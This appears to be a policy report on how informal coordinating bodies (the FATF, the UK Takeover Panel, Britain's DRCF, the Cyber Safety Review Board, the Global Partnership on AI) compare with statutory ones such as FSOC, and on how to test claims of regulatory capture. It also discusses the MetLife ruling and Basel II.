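Capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP from three quarters before the announcement to three quarters after it (95 per cent confidence interval: 4.6 to 10.5 per cent). Direct investment, share and bond purchases, and other flows such as bank loans each fell by about 3 to 3.6 per cent of GDP. From one quarter before the announcement to one quarter after it, the total effect was smaller, at 4.8 per cent of GDP.

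The headline estimate, a fall in inflows of 7.6 per cent of GDP, is probably too high. Only about a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis, and it would be surprising if a warning that restricts no payments usually reduced inflows by that much. Listings also made up only 0.7 per cent of the observations, and only 28 listed countries had enough data for the main estimates, though the result held up when the researchers rebalanced the sample.

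Lagarda and Verastegui used related methods on 86 countries, 45 of which had been on the grey list, and found a much smaller fall, between 1.3 and 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also compared inflows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. A country's underlying weaknesses do not normally worsen overnight, so the drop is good evidence that the list itself has an effect. Countries that left the list regained only 40 to 70 per cent of what they had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended. Some of the missing money may have moved to channels that the data don't cover, such as informal transfer services and stablecoins (crypto-assets tied to a currency).

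Kida and Paetzold cite one earlier study that found little systematic effect on tax havens, and another that found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad.

### Critics of the lists

Losing foreign money does not show that a listed country has less money laundering, and Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not address this. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance, in which governments pass the laws that assessors look for and change little else. The political scientist Julia Morse did find in 2019 that listed countries were more likely than others to make terrorist financing a crime in the way the FATF recommends, and attributed this to pressure from banks and investors.

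Other critics object that listing a country can make payments slower and more expensive for companies and families that have nothing to do with crime. Some research also links listing to lower development aid. Poor countries have filled much of the grey list, while large financial centres whose banks handled laundered money have rarely appeared on it. The FATF partly accepted this criticism in October 2024, when it changed its criteria to focus on its own members, as well as rich countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It had already listed two of its members, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023.

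Charities complain that governments have used the FATF's recommendation on non-profit organisations as an excuse to restrict groups they dislike. The FATF has rewritten the recommendation to discourage this, but it cannot stop a government that claims to be following its advice.

### The Takeover Panel and the City's obedience

Britain's Takeover Panel supervises bids for public companies. In the 1960s bidders often bought control from a few large shareholders at a high price and left the rest with less. Directors sometimes blocked bids that their shareholders might have welcomed. After an especially bitter contest in 1967, the Bank of England and the London Stock Exchange persuaded the City of London's trade associations to write a code, and in March 1968 they set up the Panel to apply it. The code's central principle is equal treatment for all shareholders of the same class. Under a rule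 that dates from the 1970s, anyone who acquires 30 per cent of the votes must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares.

Several companies and their bankers defied the code in its first year, and ministers made clear that they might legislate instead. In 1969 the City reorganised the Panel under a full-time professional head, and the trade associations undertook to discipline members who ignored the Panel. Bankers thus had to choose between following a code they had helped to write and facing a regulator designed by someone else.

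The Panel also suited its users. Many of its staff were on loan from banks, law firms and accountants and knew the business. A banker could ring them during a bid and get a ruling within hours, while a lawsuit could take months. The penalties were mostly public criticism and, in serious cases, "cold-shouldering", in which City firms refuse to act for the offender on takeovers. Cold-shouldering matters because a bidder can hardly buy a listed company without a bank and a broker. In 1989 the Panel ruled that Guinness, the drinks company, had broken the code during its purchase of Distillers three years earlier and owed former Distillers shareholders about £85 million. Guinness paid, although no statute required it to.

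### The Datafin judgment

In 1986 the printing company Norton Opax was bidding for a rival, McCorquodale. Datafin, part of a competing bid, complained that Norton Opax had broken the code by working with an investor who was buying McCorquodale shares. The Panel rejected the complaint, and Datafin went to court. The Panel argued that judges could not review its decisions because its authority did not come from a statute or from the Crown.

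The Court of Appeal disagreed in December 1986. Lawyers usually date the judgment to 1987, when the law reports published it. The judges considered what the Panel did as well as where its authority came from. Sir John Donaldson, the senior judge, observed that the Panel operated "without visible means of legal support". He noted that the government had chosen to rely on it instead of legislating, and that bodies with legal powers could punish people who defied it. The judges concluded that the Panel was performing a public duty, so the courts could review it.

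Datafin still lost, because the judges found nothing wrong with the ruling. They added that courts should normally let a bid run its course and correct the Panel afterwards, for the guidance of future bidders. This removed much of the incentive to sue just to delay a bid. The case made the Panel answerable to the courts about twenty years before it gained legal powers of its own.

### Why Parliament converted a body that worked

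The Panel became a statutory body because a 2004 EU directive required each member state to name a takeover authority and give it the powers to enforce the rules. No scandal preceded the change, and the Panel had not campaigned for it. Britain had resisted earlier drafts of the directive for years, partly because it feared that a statute would bring American-style litigation. British negotiators secured wording that let national courts continue declining to intervene in live bids.

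Temporary regulations put the Panel on a statutory footing in May 2006, and the Companies Act 2006 replaced them in April 2007 with a permanent system that covered more companies. The act lets the Panel make binding rules, demand documents, order compensation and ask a court to enforce its rulings. These powers took it from step 2 to steps 4, 5 and 6 at once. Parliament let the Panel keep writing its own code and choosing many of its members, and barred shareholders from suing for damages merely because a bidder broke a rule.

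Of the five candidate conditions, the Panel met two, having reputable expert staff and a point at which it could make bidders comply. It had met both for decades without gaining a statute, and if anything its success made one seem unnecessary to British ministers. The statute came because European lawmakers imposed an obligation, which none of the five conditions describes.

The EU obligation better explains the timing of the statute than pressure on the informal system does, because that pressure had not led ministers to propose a statute before the directive. The system may still have begun to need help by then. Since the 1980s, financial regulators had backed the Panel with their own rules, including one that barred authorised firms from acting for people who were likely to ignore the code. Foreign bidders and hedge funds, which cared less about their reputation in the City, had also become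 more common.

The new powers proved useful against someone the City could not easily shame. In 2017 the Panel ordered Dave King, a businessman based in South Africa, to offer to buy the remaining shares in Rangers, the Scottish football club, because he and his associates had together acquired more than 30 per cent. King refused, so the Panel used its power to go to court for the first time, and the Scottish courts ordered him to make the offer. In 2019 the Panel also had him cold-shouldered for four years.

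### Where this kind of influence runs out

None of the three bodies worked entirely without law. National supervisors enforce the Basel standards, banks fear fines when they deal with grey-listed countries, and ministers could have replaced the Takeover Panel with a regulator. Each body set a standard or made a judgement and relied on others' legal powers to back it. Their decisions were also easy to act on. A legislator can copy a figure of 72.5 per cent, a bank's software can read a list of countries, and a broker can tell whether the Panel has told it to stop.

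The influence weakens when a standard burdens the country that must enforce it. American regulators can enforce Basel III whenever they choose, but American banks would have to hold the capital, and no foreign supervisor can force them to. In 1987 the United States and Britain could threaten to keep foreign banks out of their markets, but few governments could credibly make that threat to the United States today.

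It also fails against governments that can manage without the approval of foreign banks, or that have powerful allies. North Korea has stayed on the black list for more than a decade. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not put it on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine, because its members decide by consensus and did not agree.

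## Coordinating bodies that stayed informal or were closed

The Basel Committee and the FATF have lasted for decades because supervisors and banks have their own reasons to act on what they publish. The seven informal bodies below have had less outside support. None gained the power to compel a company, and four have ended.

| Body | Years | Task | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, Britain | Since 2020 | Coordinate four regulators of online business | Still voluntary |
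| Council of Financial Regulators, Australia | Since 1998 | Coordinate financial regulators and the Treasury | Still without powers |
| Financial Stability and Development Council, India | Since 2010 | The same, under the finance minister | Still without a statute |
| Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group, United States | 1977–1981 | Align the regulation of toxic substances | Closed under a new president |
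| Cyber Safety Review Board, United States | 2022–2025 | Investigate major cyberattacks | New government dismissed all members |
| Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, United States | 1985–1990 | Agree scientific definitions for genetic engineering | Replaced after disputes between agencies |
| Global Partnership on AI | 2020–2024 | Run international projects on AI | Merged into the OECD's work |

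### Where members or ministers preferred informality

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, formed Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in July 2020. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says it was an observer before becoming a full member in April 2021. The regulators' aims can conflict. For example, Google planned to block other companies' tracking cookies in its Chrome browser, which would have given people more privacy but deprived rival advertising firms of data that Google could still collect.

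The forum cannot give its members orders. In April 2021 the three founders acknowledged "potential limitations of a voluntary approach" and suggested that the government give regulators legal duties to consult and cooperate with one another, according to the House of Lords Library.

In 2019 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee counted 13 bodies with some responsibility for regulating the online world and proposed a Digital Authority to coordinate them. In December 2021 it called the new forum "a small step", as reported in UK Parliament's *Digital regulation still not joined-up and effective enough* (2021). It proposed turning the forum into a statutory Digital Regulation Board with an independent chair, more members and the power to resolve conflicts between members, as the European Data Protection Board can.

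The government refused in March 2022. It argued that a body able to direct regulators might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability", and that ministers and Parliament should settle conflicts between regulators' responsibilities. It accepted that cooperation sometimes needs a legal basis. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 later required the CMA to consult other regulators in certain cases, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gave the ICO a similar duty. These duties were roughly what the forum's members had asked for, but the forum itself gained no powers.

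The forum has since worked increasingly on AI. In 2024 it opened a trial service, the AI and Digital Hub, which gave informal advice to companies with questions that involved more than one regulator. In January 2025 it published work on AI assurance, meaning checks on whether an AI system works as its maker claims, according to DRCF's *News & Events*. Its next annual plan covered agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision (MLex's *UK digital regulators to focus on agentic AI, smart data, cybersecurity* (2025)).

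The DRCF (2026) then announced research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks and a review of the rules for managing them. In June it asked the public which risks people would accept in return for AI's benefits, and what tools could keep those risks tolerable (Regulation Tomorrow's *DRCF publishes call for input in relation to consumer interest and AI* (2026)). In July it described how the four regulators use generative AI, according to SCL's *DRCF shares insights about innovating with generative AI* (2026). All of this is advice or research, and only the individual regulators can act against a company.

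Australia's Council of Financial Regulators dates from 1998, when Australia moved bank supervision out of its central bank, a year after Britain announced the same change. The head of the central bank chairs it, and the other members are the bank supervisor, the markets regulator and the Treasury. In 2014 a government inquiry under the banker David Murray considered putting the council into statute but decided against it. The members already had the powers they needed over firms, and a statutory council would have raised the question of whether it could overrule them.

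India's finance minister chairs the country's Financial Stability and Development Council, which the government created in December 2010. Months earlier, the markets regulator had barred 14 insurers from selling investment products without its approval. This led to a public dispute with the insurance regulator, which the government had to settle in the insurance regulator's favour. The Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, feared that a council under the finance minister would weaken its independence. As a compromise, the bank's governor chairs the sub-committee that does much of the council's work.

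In 2013 a government commission on financial law recommended giving the Indian council a statute and more authority, and supplied a draft financial code. No government has brought the full code before parliament. India therefore had a text ready, which is part of the second candidate condition for conversion, but no sponsor willing to introduce it.

### Closed by a new government

In 1977, under President Jimmy Carter, the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the Food and Drug Administration, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed to coordinate their work on toxic substances through the Interagency Regulatory Liaison Group. Washington was writing many new health rules at the time, and a single chemical could concern all four agencies. Vinyl chloride, for instance, endangered factory workers, polluted the air and was used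 as a propellant in some cosmetics and household sprays.

The group shared information and wrote common guidelines, but it left each agency to judge for itself how dangerous a substance was. The National Academies' *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, part of a report published in 1983, explains why. Officials wanted to keep their discretion over policy, the agencies dealt with different kinds of exposure and had different priorities, and they had no obvious formal mechanism for working together.

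President Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and the group closed that year. Reagan wanted to limit regulation rather than make it more consistent, and he gave the job of reviewing agencies' rules to the Office of Management and Budget, which works directly for the president. *Health and Safety*, Viscusi's early assessment of risk regulation, called the new oversight group the dominant force for improvement up to then. On that view, the country lost little when the older group closed. But the new reviewers had a different task, and agencies no longer had a shared forum for their scientists.

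The Cyber Safety Review Board ended even more abruptly. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in May 2021, after the SolarWinds attack, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022, according to MeriTalk. Its members, government officials and company executives, investigated major attacks and recommended improvements. The cyber agency CISA managed and funded the board, which had no legal power to demand documents or testimony.

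The department drafted a bill in 2023 to put the board into law (DFRLab, *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). The bill's supporters got a hearing in January 2024, but the witnesses disagreed about how the board should work (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators and thought only such an agency should be able to issue subpoenas, warning that part-time members from rival companies could use them against competitors. John Miller, speaking for 80 large technology companies, wanted any law to keep what companies told the board out of lawsuits and enforcement cases. Congress did not pass any such law.

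On 20 January 2025, the first day of Donald Trump's second term, a memo ended all memberships of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board (TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal*). The stated reason was a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The board had just begun to investigate Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telecoms networks. A former member expected that any successors would have to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the department's deputy secretary told senators in February that the department planned to re-establish the board "at the right time", and that senators were still asking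 for it more than four months after the dismissals.

The board had met several of the candidate conditions. It had described serious failures in its investigations, it had expert members, and its parent department had written a bill. But the administration that was the bill's main sponsor lost power, and an executive order could not protect the board from the next administration. Both the liaison group and the review board closed after the presidency changed parties. Lewis found that US agencies were more likely to close after such a change.

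Two bills proposed in 2026 would create new boards by statute. Senator Ed Markey's bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, with the Senate's approval and no more than three from one party. The board could subpoena witnesses, which would put it at step 4 of the scale, but it could not assign legal fault. It would investigate attacks carried out by AI agents, including near misses. AI companies currently control most investigations of such incidents. In November, after a series of technology outages, legislators from both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Neither bill has become law.

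### Agencies that disagreed over genetic engineering

American regulators had to deal with genetic engineering before Congress had passed any law written for it. In 1984 a federal judge stopped a field trial of altered bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, because the National Institutes of Health had approved it without properly studying its environmental effects. A White House working group responded by dividing responsibility by product. The Food and Drug Administration would handle food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture would handle plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency would handle pesticides and some microbes. The White House published this plan, the Coordinated Framework, in June 1986.

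The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee, set up in October 1985, was supposed to make the plan work. It consisted of senior officials from those three agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. Its hardest task was to agree on which organisms needed review before anyone released them outdoors.

One proposed test was whether an organism combined genes from different genera (groups of related species). Under that test, a soil bacterium with a gene from another genus would need review, but one with only a deleted gene would not. Some officials objected that the technique used to make an organism is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

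The definition also affected how much each agency could regulate. The Environmental Protection Agency relied partly on a law about new chemicals, so its authority over many microbes depended on which ones counted as new. A scientific committee could not easily settle a question that would expand one member's powers but not another's. After years of argument, the government replaced the committee in 1990 with one that focused on research. The dispute went to a White House council under Vice President Dan Quayle, and in February 1992 the White House issued a policy that based oversight on an organism's characteristics and risk rather than on how it was made.

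This case supports the British government's later argument that elected politicians should settle conflicts between regulators. The committee needed someone above it to make the decision, though this doesn't show that an informal committee is useless before politicians settle a conflict.

### A partnership with no agreed purpose

The Global Partnership on AI grew out of a Canadian and French plan for an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. It began in 2020 with 15 founding members. The United States joined only after the organisers changed the name, because the first Trump administration disliked the association with climate change. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) describes this history.

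The partnership had three problems. Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the working groups, so other members felt the two founders controlled the work. The organisers had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, which left the budget uncertain and led to frequent staff turnover. Governments would also have found it almost impossible to pay another government's research centre. Finally, members disagreed about the partnership's purpose. Experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that the partnership should produce practical tools.

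Meanwhile the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which hosted the partnership's secretariat, was producing a definition of AI and a way to classify AI systems that other bodies could use. In July 2024 it announced that the partnership would merge with the OECD's own AI work. The merged body kept the partnership's name, gained a more dependable budget and brought together 44 countries. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years.

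### The case for staying informal

Speed is the easiest advantage of informality to demonstrate. The British government published its plans for regulating online safety in April 2019, and Parliament passed the law in October 2023. The DRCF needed only an agreement between three regulators, and it had been working for more than three years by then. Informality can save time internationally too. Discussions among the G7 countries in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD's AI principles in 2019, and the G20 based its own principles on them.

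Vabulas and Snidal count candour among the advantages for states, and it matters to regulators too. A regulator might mention an early worry about a bank or a chemical to colleagues who can only advise, but has more reason to be careful if they can later vote to overrule it. The four American agencies in the liaison group would probably have shared less with a body that could take decisions away from them.

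A third argument is that a new authority would have added bureaucracy and made it harder to say who was responsible. With 13 bodies already involved in British digital regulation, it would have created another set of boundaries to argue over. If a board overruled the ICO on a privacy question and the decision went badly, each could blame the other in front of Parliament. Under the present arrangement, the ICO has to defend its own decisions.

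These arguments are strongest for bodies whose members already hold powers, and weaker for a body that must get information from companies. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, can issue subpoenas, and airlines and manufacturers still help with its investigations. It cannot fine anyone, which suggests that the power to punish harms candour more than the power to demand information. Staying informal also does not remove laws that forbid regulators to share confidential information, a problem the British government acknowledged in 2022.

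### What they achieved without powers

The best evidence comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 it reported that a Chinese group's theft of senior American officials' emails from Microsoft "should never have happened", and it blamed the company's security culture, according to The Record. Sixteen of the report's 25 recommendations applied to Microsoft. In *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* (2024), Brad Smith, the company's president, accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised and promised Congress to act on all 16. Microsoft also tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security.

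Microsoft's changes had other causes besides the board's report. The company had begun its security programme in November 2023, before the report, and expanded it in January 2024 after a Russian attack. It also sells a great deal to the federal government, and Smith was testifying under pressure from legislators. But Microsoft matched its plans to the individual recommendations, so the report probably changed what the company did. The board's first two reviews had less obvious effects. Wheeler complained that both reached simple conclusions everyone could agree on, and compared them to finding that a plane crashed because the pilot flew into the ground.

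Australia's council also has good evidence in its favour. In October 2021 the bank supervisor told lenders to check whether new borrowers could still repay at interest rates three percentage points higher than their loan's, up from 2.5. The other council members supported the decision, and the supervisor used its own powers to carry it out. Britain's Standing Committee had a similar design before the run on Northern Rock, so design alone doesn't explain Australia's better record. Australia has had no comparable bank run, so its council has never faced the same test. Informality did not help when the council needed new law. The council advised the government in 2012 to let authorities take over a failing clearing house, but parliament didn't pass the necessary act until 2024.

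In India, the council helped regulators create a system that lets customers send their financial records from one institution to another. The central bank licenses the companies that move the data, but the records come from banks, insurers and pension funds under different regulators, so all of those regulators had to agree.

The evidence for the DRCF is more mixed. In February 2022 the CMA, after working closely with the ICO, accepted legally binding commitments from Google on its cookie plan. The two regulators had conflicting aims but reached a common position without a board to impose one. They might have done so without the forum, however, and the commitments depended on the CMA's statutory powers. The British government has pointed out that Australia and the Netherlands set up similar forums, which shows that other regulators liked the idea but not that companies or consumers benefited.

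The liaison group left documents that other officials could use, including common guidelines for laboratory tests of chemicals, which can save a manufacturer from repeating a test for a second agency. In 1979 the group also published a joint account of how scientists identify substances that may cause cancer, and the White House science office issued its own review of the subject in 1985. The Biotechnology Science Coordinating Committee can be credited with less, because a different group had drafted the framework that still divides responsibility between the agencies.

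According to Brookings, the Global Partnership on AI produced few useful results, and its clearest success was growing from 15 to 29 members. That growth helped the OECD involve more countries, but it measures diplomatic interest rather than use of the partnership's work.

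## Powers that were captured, blocked or left unused

Some bodies gain legal powers and then barely use them. In 2010 the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council and let it place large financial companies that aren't banks under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. The Council chose four companies, the last in 2014, and by the end of 2018 none of them remained under that supervision. Capture can produce such a record, but so can a lost court case or a change of government.

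### From a working group to a council

On 19 October 1987 the main American share index fell by more than a fifth. In March 1988 President Ronald Reagan set up the Working Group on Financial Markets through *Executive Order 12631* (National Archives, 1988). Its members were the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Reagan asked them to review the studies of the crash and look for private-sector solutions wherever possible. The group could not compel companies to act, and other agencies had to give it information only as far as existing law allowed. It was at step 1 of the scale.

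*Financial Regulatory Coordination* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, says that from 1994 the group coordinated regulators' responses to market events more generally. Its most important advice was to regulate less. In 1998 the head of the futures commission, Brooksley Born, asked whether privately negotiated derivatives needed more oversight, and the group's other three members publicly objected. After Born left, the group recommended exempting most such contracts between large institutions, and Congress did so in December 2000. Eight years later derivatives nearly bankrupted the insurer AIG, and the government committed up to $182 billion to rescue it.

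The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Council in response to that crisis. The Working Group continued to exist, so the Council took over its function without legally replacing it. The Council has ten voting members, mostly the heads of federal financial regulators, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. Designating a company requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary's, so a minister of the elected government has a veto. The Federal Reserve then sets the designated company's capital, liquidity and other requirements. Like Britain's Financial Policy Committee, the Council reaches step 5 through another regulator.

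| Company | Designated | Released | Reason for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG, insurer | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote, after AIG had shrunk |
| GE Capital, lender | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after it sold most of its business |
| Prudential Financial, insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife, insurer | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

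GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can work. Its parent, General Electric, cut the lender's assets by more than half and openly aimed to escape the stricter supervision. Investors also wanted General Electric to concentrate on manufacturing, so designation was probably only one reason for the cuts. In 2012 the Council also used a separate power to designate eight companies that clear trades or move payments, and none sued. Of the four companies in the table, only MetLife sued, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss.

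### Why a judge released MetLife

The Council screened companies in three stages, and MetLife did not learn that it was under scrutiny until it reached the third, in July 2013. Its representatives then met the Council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. In December 2014 the Council voted 9 to 1 to designate MetLife, with the Council's insurance expert voting against.

In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), federal judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the Council's designation of MetLife on two grounds, the first being that the Council had departed from its own published guidance without admitting it.

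- **Likelihood of trouble.** The 2012 guidance listed six categories of evidence. Size, interconnectedness and how easily others could replace the company's services showed how far its distress would spread. Debt, reliance on short-term funding and existing supervision showed how vulnerable it was to distress in the first place. For MetLife, the Council used all six to judge the spread and simply assumed the distress.
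- **Severity of the damage.** The guidance defined a threat as one that would significantly damage the wider economy. The Council added up what others had at stake, such as $30.6 billion of securities that MetLife's funding agreements backed, but never estimated how much they would lose. It also refused to deduct $48.7 billion of collateral, arguing that creditors who sold the collateral would spread the distress in another way. It did not put a figure on that effect either.

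Collyer's second reason for ruling against the Council was that it had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on a 2015 Supreme Court decision that faulted the Environmental Protection Agency for ignoring costs when it decided whether regulating power plants was "appropriate". The Council argued that Dodd-Frank told it to weigh "risk-related" factors, and that Congress had explicitly asked for cost-benefit analysis elsewhere in the act. Collyer answered that billions of dollars in new costs could make MetLife more likely to fail.

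The first ground is stronger, because the Council could have met it by following its guidance or openly changing it. The second is more doubtful, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written its standards for insurers, so nobody could have calculated the cost with much confidence. The government appealed but dropped its appeal in January 2018, under a new president, so no appeals court settled the matter.

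### Guidance that changes with the president

In December 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, the Council adopted guidance that went further than Collyer had required. The Council would first ask regulators to deal with risky activities across a whole industry and would designate a company only if that failed. It would also estimate the likelihood of distress and compare costs with benefits. In November 2023, under President Joe Biden, it dropped these conditions.

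Trump's second administration began restoring them. Treasury staff presented possible changes on 11 December 2025, according to Reg Report's *Regulators consider revisions to guidance for determining nonbank financial firms* (2025), and the Council published a proposal on 25 March 2026. *Back to the Future* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Debevoise, describes the proposal as largely a return to the 2019 approach. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported that it would also add an "off-ramp", giving a company or its regulators time to fix a problem before the Council designated the company. The Council would have to consider economic growth as part of financial stability.

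ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), a statement from the investment fund industry's association, welcomed the proposal and noted that the vote was unanimous. Three campaign groups objected in Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026) that the proposal would make risky firms harder to designate. In July, staff summarised the public comments for the Council, which was still working on the final text, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026).

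The power had gone unused under both versions. CIGFO, a group of inspectors general, reported in its *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that the Council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. The Council said it had not selected any company for the committee to consider. The auditors accepted that other committees were monitoring risks, and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under in-depth review.

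### How to test a claim of capture

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture begins with the public interest, which is hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests judging it by the purposes that Congress has written into statutes.

The test also requires evidence that the industry caused policy to shift in its favour, and this evidence is often thin. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, which protected existing stations from competitors, and the decision became a textbook example of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the records and found no sign that broadcasters had pressed for the decision improperly. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported it too.

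Capture can also mean less regulation. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where companies get rules weakened or left unenforced, contrary to the public interest. They consider deregulation by elected politicians less likely to be corrosive capture than deregulation that an agency starts on its own, because voters have had a chance to approve it.

Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* gives a simple calculation for deciding whether a captured regulation is still worth keeping. Let B be the regulation's benefits, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify regulating at all. Capture is strong if B − K is at least η but B − K − C is below it. Suppose benefits are 100, costs are 60 and η is zero. A loss of 15 leaves a net benefit of 25, so the capture is weak and reform makes more sense than repeal.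 A loss of 50 makes the capture strong, because it leaves the public 10 worse off than with no regulation.

### Did banks capture Basel II?

In 2004 the Basel Committee published Basel II for its members to write into their own law. It let large banks use their own estimates of risk to calculate how much capital they needed. In 2008 many of those banks needed rescuing. Two 2012 articles in the *Review of International Political Economy* disagreed about how much influence the banks had had over the rules.

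Ranjit Lall argued that large international banks had captured the process. Their trade association, the Institute of International Finance, reached the committee early and had personal contacts with committee members. Smaller banks and banks in developing countries arrived after the committee had settled the main ideas. Lall traced how the committee's drafts moved towards what the Institute had asked for, including the use of banks' own ratings of borrowers. A trial calculation with 26 American banks was consistent with his argument, as it showed that minimum capital would fall by 15.5 per cent in total and by 26 per cent at the median bank.

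Kevin Young examined the lobbying through interviews and documents and was more sceptical. He found that the banks had exceptional access but often failed to change the committee's mind, and that regulators sometimes resisted what lobbyists wanted.

The history of individual rules supports both of them. Banks wanted to use their full credit models, including their estimates of how likely borrowers are to default together. The committee let them supply only certain inputs, such as each borrower's probability of default, and wrote the formula itself. Banks also opposed a new capital charge for operational risk, meaning losses from fraud, error or system failure. The committee kept the charge but cut its target from about 20 per cent of minimum capital to 12. The banks won more clearly in 2003, when the committee agreed that their capital needed to cover only unexpected losses.

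The test gives a mixed result. The committee had said it wanted to keep the total capital in the system roughly the same, which is a usable measure of the public interest. The American trial showed a large shift away from that aim, although the committee later raised requirements under the model-based approaches by 6 per cent to compensate. The banks clearly sought lower requirements, but it is harder to show that their lobbying caused the shift. Many supervisors sincerely believed that banks' models measured risk better than fixed weights, and they depended on banks for the data. The political scientist Nolan McCarty has shown that in complex fields, regulators who need an industry's information can favour it in their decisions even while pursuing the public interest.

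Governments also pressed for changes. In 2001 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, attacked the draft as a threat to small companies, and the committee then lowered the capital requirement for loans to them.

Lall's account is more convincing if the early decision to rely on banks' own ratings mattered most. But Young's findings, unlike Lall's account, explain why banks failed to win approval for full credit models and had to accept an operational risk charge. Banks probably weakened some parts of Basel II, which amounts to weak capture of those rules. Neither article shows that the public would have been better off without any accord.

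### What explains the Council's record

The best candidate for capture at the Council is its treatment of asset managers, which invest other people's money. In September 2013 the Treasury's Office of Financial Research published a study of the risks they posed, and the industry campaigned hard against designation. In July 2014 the Council shifted its focus from individual managers to the industry's products and activities. The industry's intent and action are well documented. But Dodd-Frank required the Council to consider whether a company owned its assets or merely managed them, since losses on managed assets fall mainly on the fund's investors. So it isn't clear that policy moved away from the public interest, judged by Carpenter's statutory standard.

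The court ruling for MetLife directly released only that company, but it gave officials reason to fear losing again. It doesn't explain why the Council released AIG and Prudential, which had not sued.

**Political reversal** better explains those two releases. In April 2017 Trump ordered the Treasury to review the designation process, and the Council released AIG five months later and Prudential the following year. Both insurers had arguments on the merits, especially AIG, which had sold many businesses and exited most of the derivatives positions that ruined it. The guidance changes in 2019, 2023 and 2026 also followed changes of president.

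Under Biden, the government wanted a usable power but still designated nobody, probably because it lacked time and not only because of reversal. The Council did not finish its new guidance until November 2023, 14 months before Biden left office, and MetLife's case had taken 17 months from notification to the final vote.

**Lack of staff.** In 2018 the Treasury cut the Office of Financial Research, which supplies the Council's data, by about a third. The Council's approved budget for fiscal year 2027 is $9.3 million, including the office of its insurance expert, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The staff this budget can support would struggle to prepare several cases as large as MetLife's at once. But the designations stopped more than three years before the 2018 cuts, so the staff shortage was at most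 a contributing cause.

Political reversal therefore explains most of the Council's record since 2017, and the court ruling made the power slower and riskier to use. Industry lobbying may have made both administrations more cautious, but an elected government that had promised deregulation would probably have made much the same changes without it.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Most of the evidence on preventing capture comes from case studies of American agencies, and Moss and Carpenter bring many of these studies together. They show that some agencies resist industry better than others, but the evidence seldom isolates a single safeguard as the reason.

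| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public comment on draft rules | At the Transportation Department, state and local officials offered views that could balance those of business | Companies can afford more lawyers |
| Consumer representatives with an official role | They seem to work best when they are expert and share one purpose | They need lasting support |
| In-house experts | Food, drug and disease agencies have been more independent of industry than the firearms bureau | The agencies differ in other ways |
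| Press coverage | Mine inspectors became stricter after well-publicised disasters | Attention fades |
| Several regulators for one industry | Economic models suggest that collusion becomes more costly | It can spread scarce expertise too thinly |

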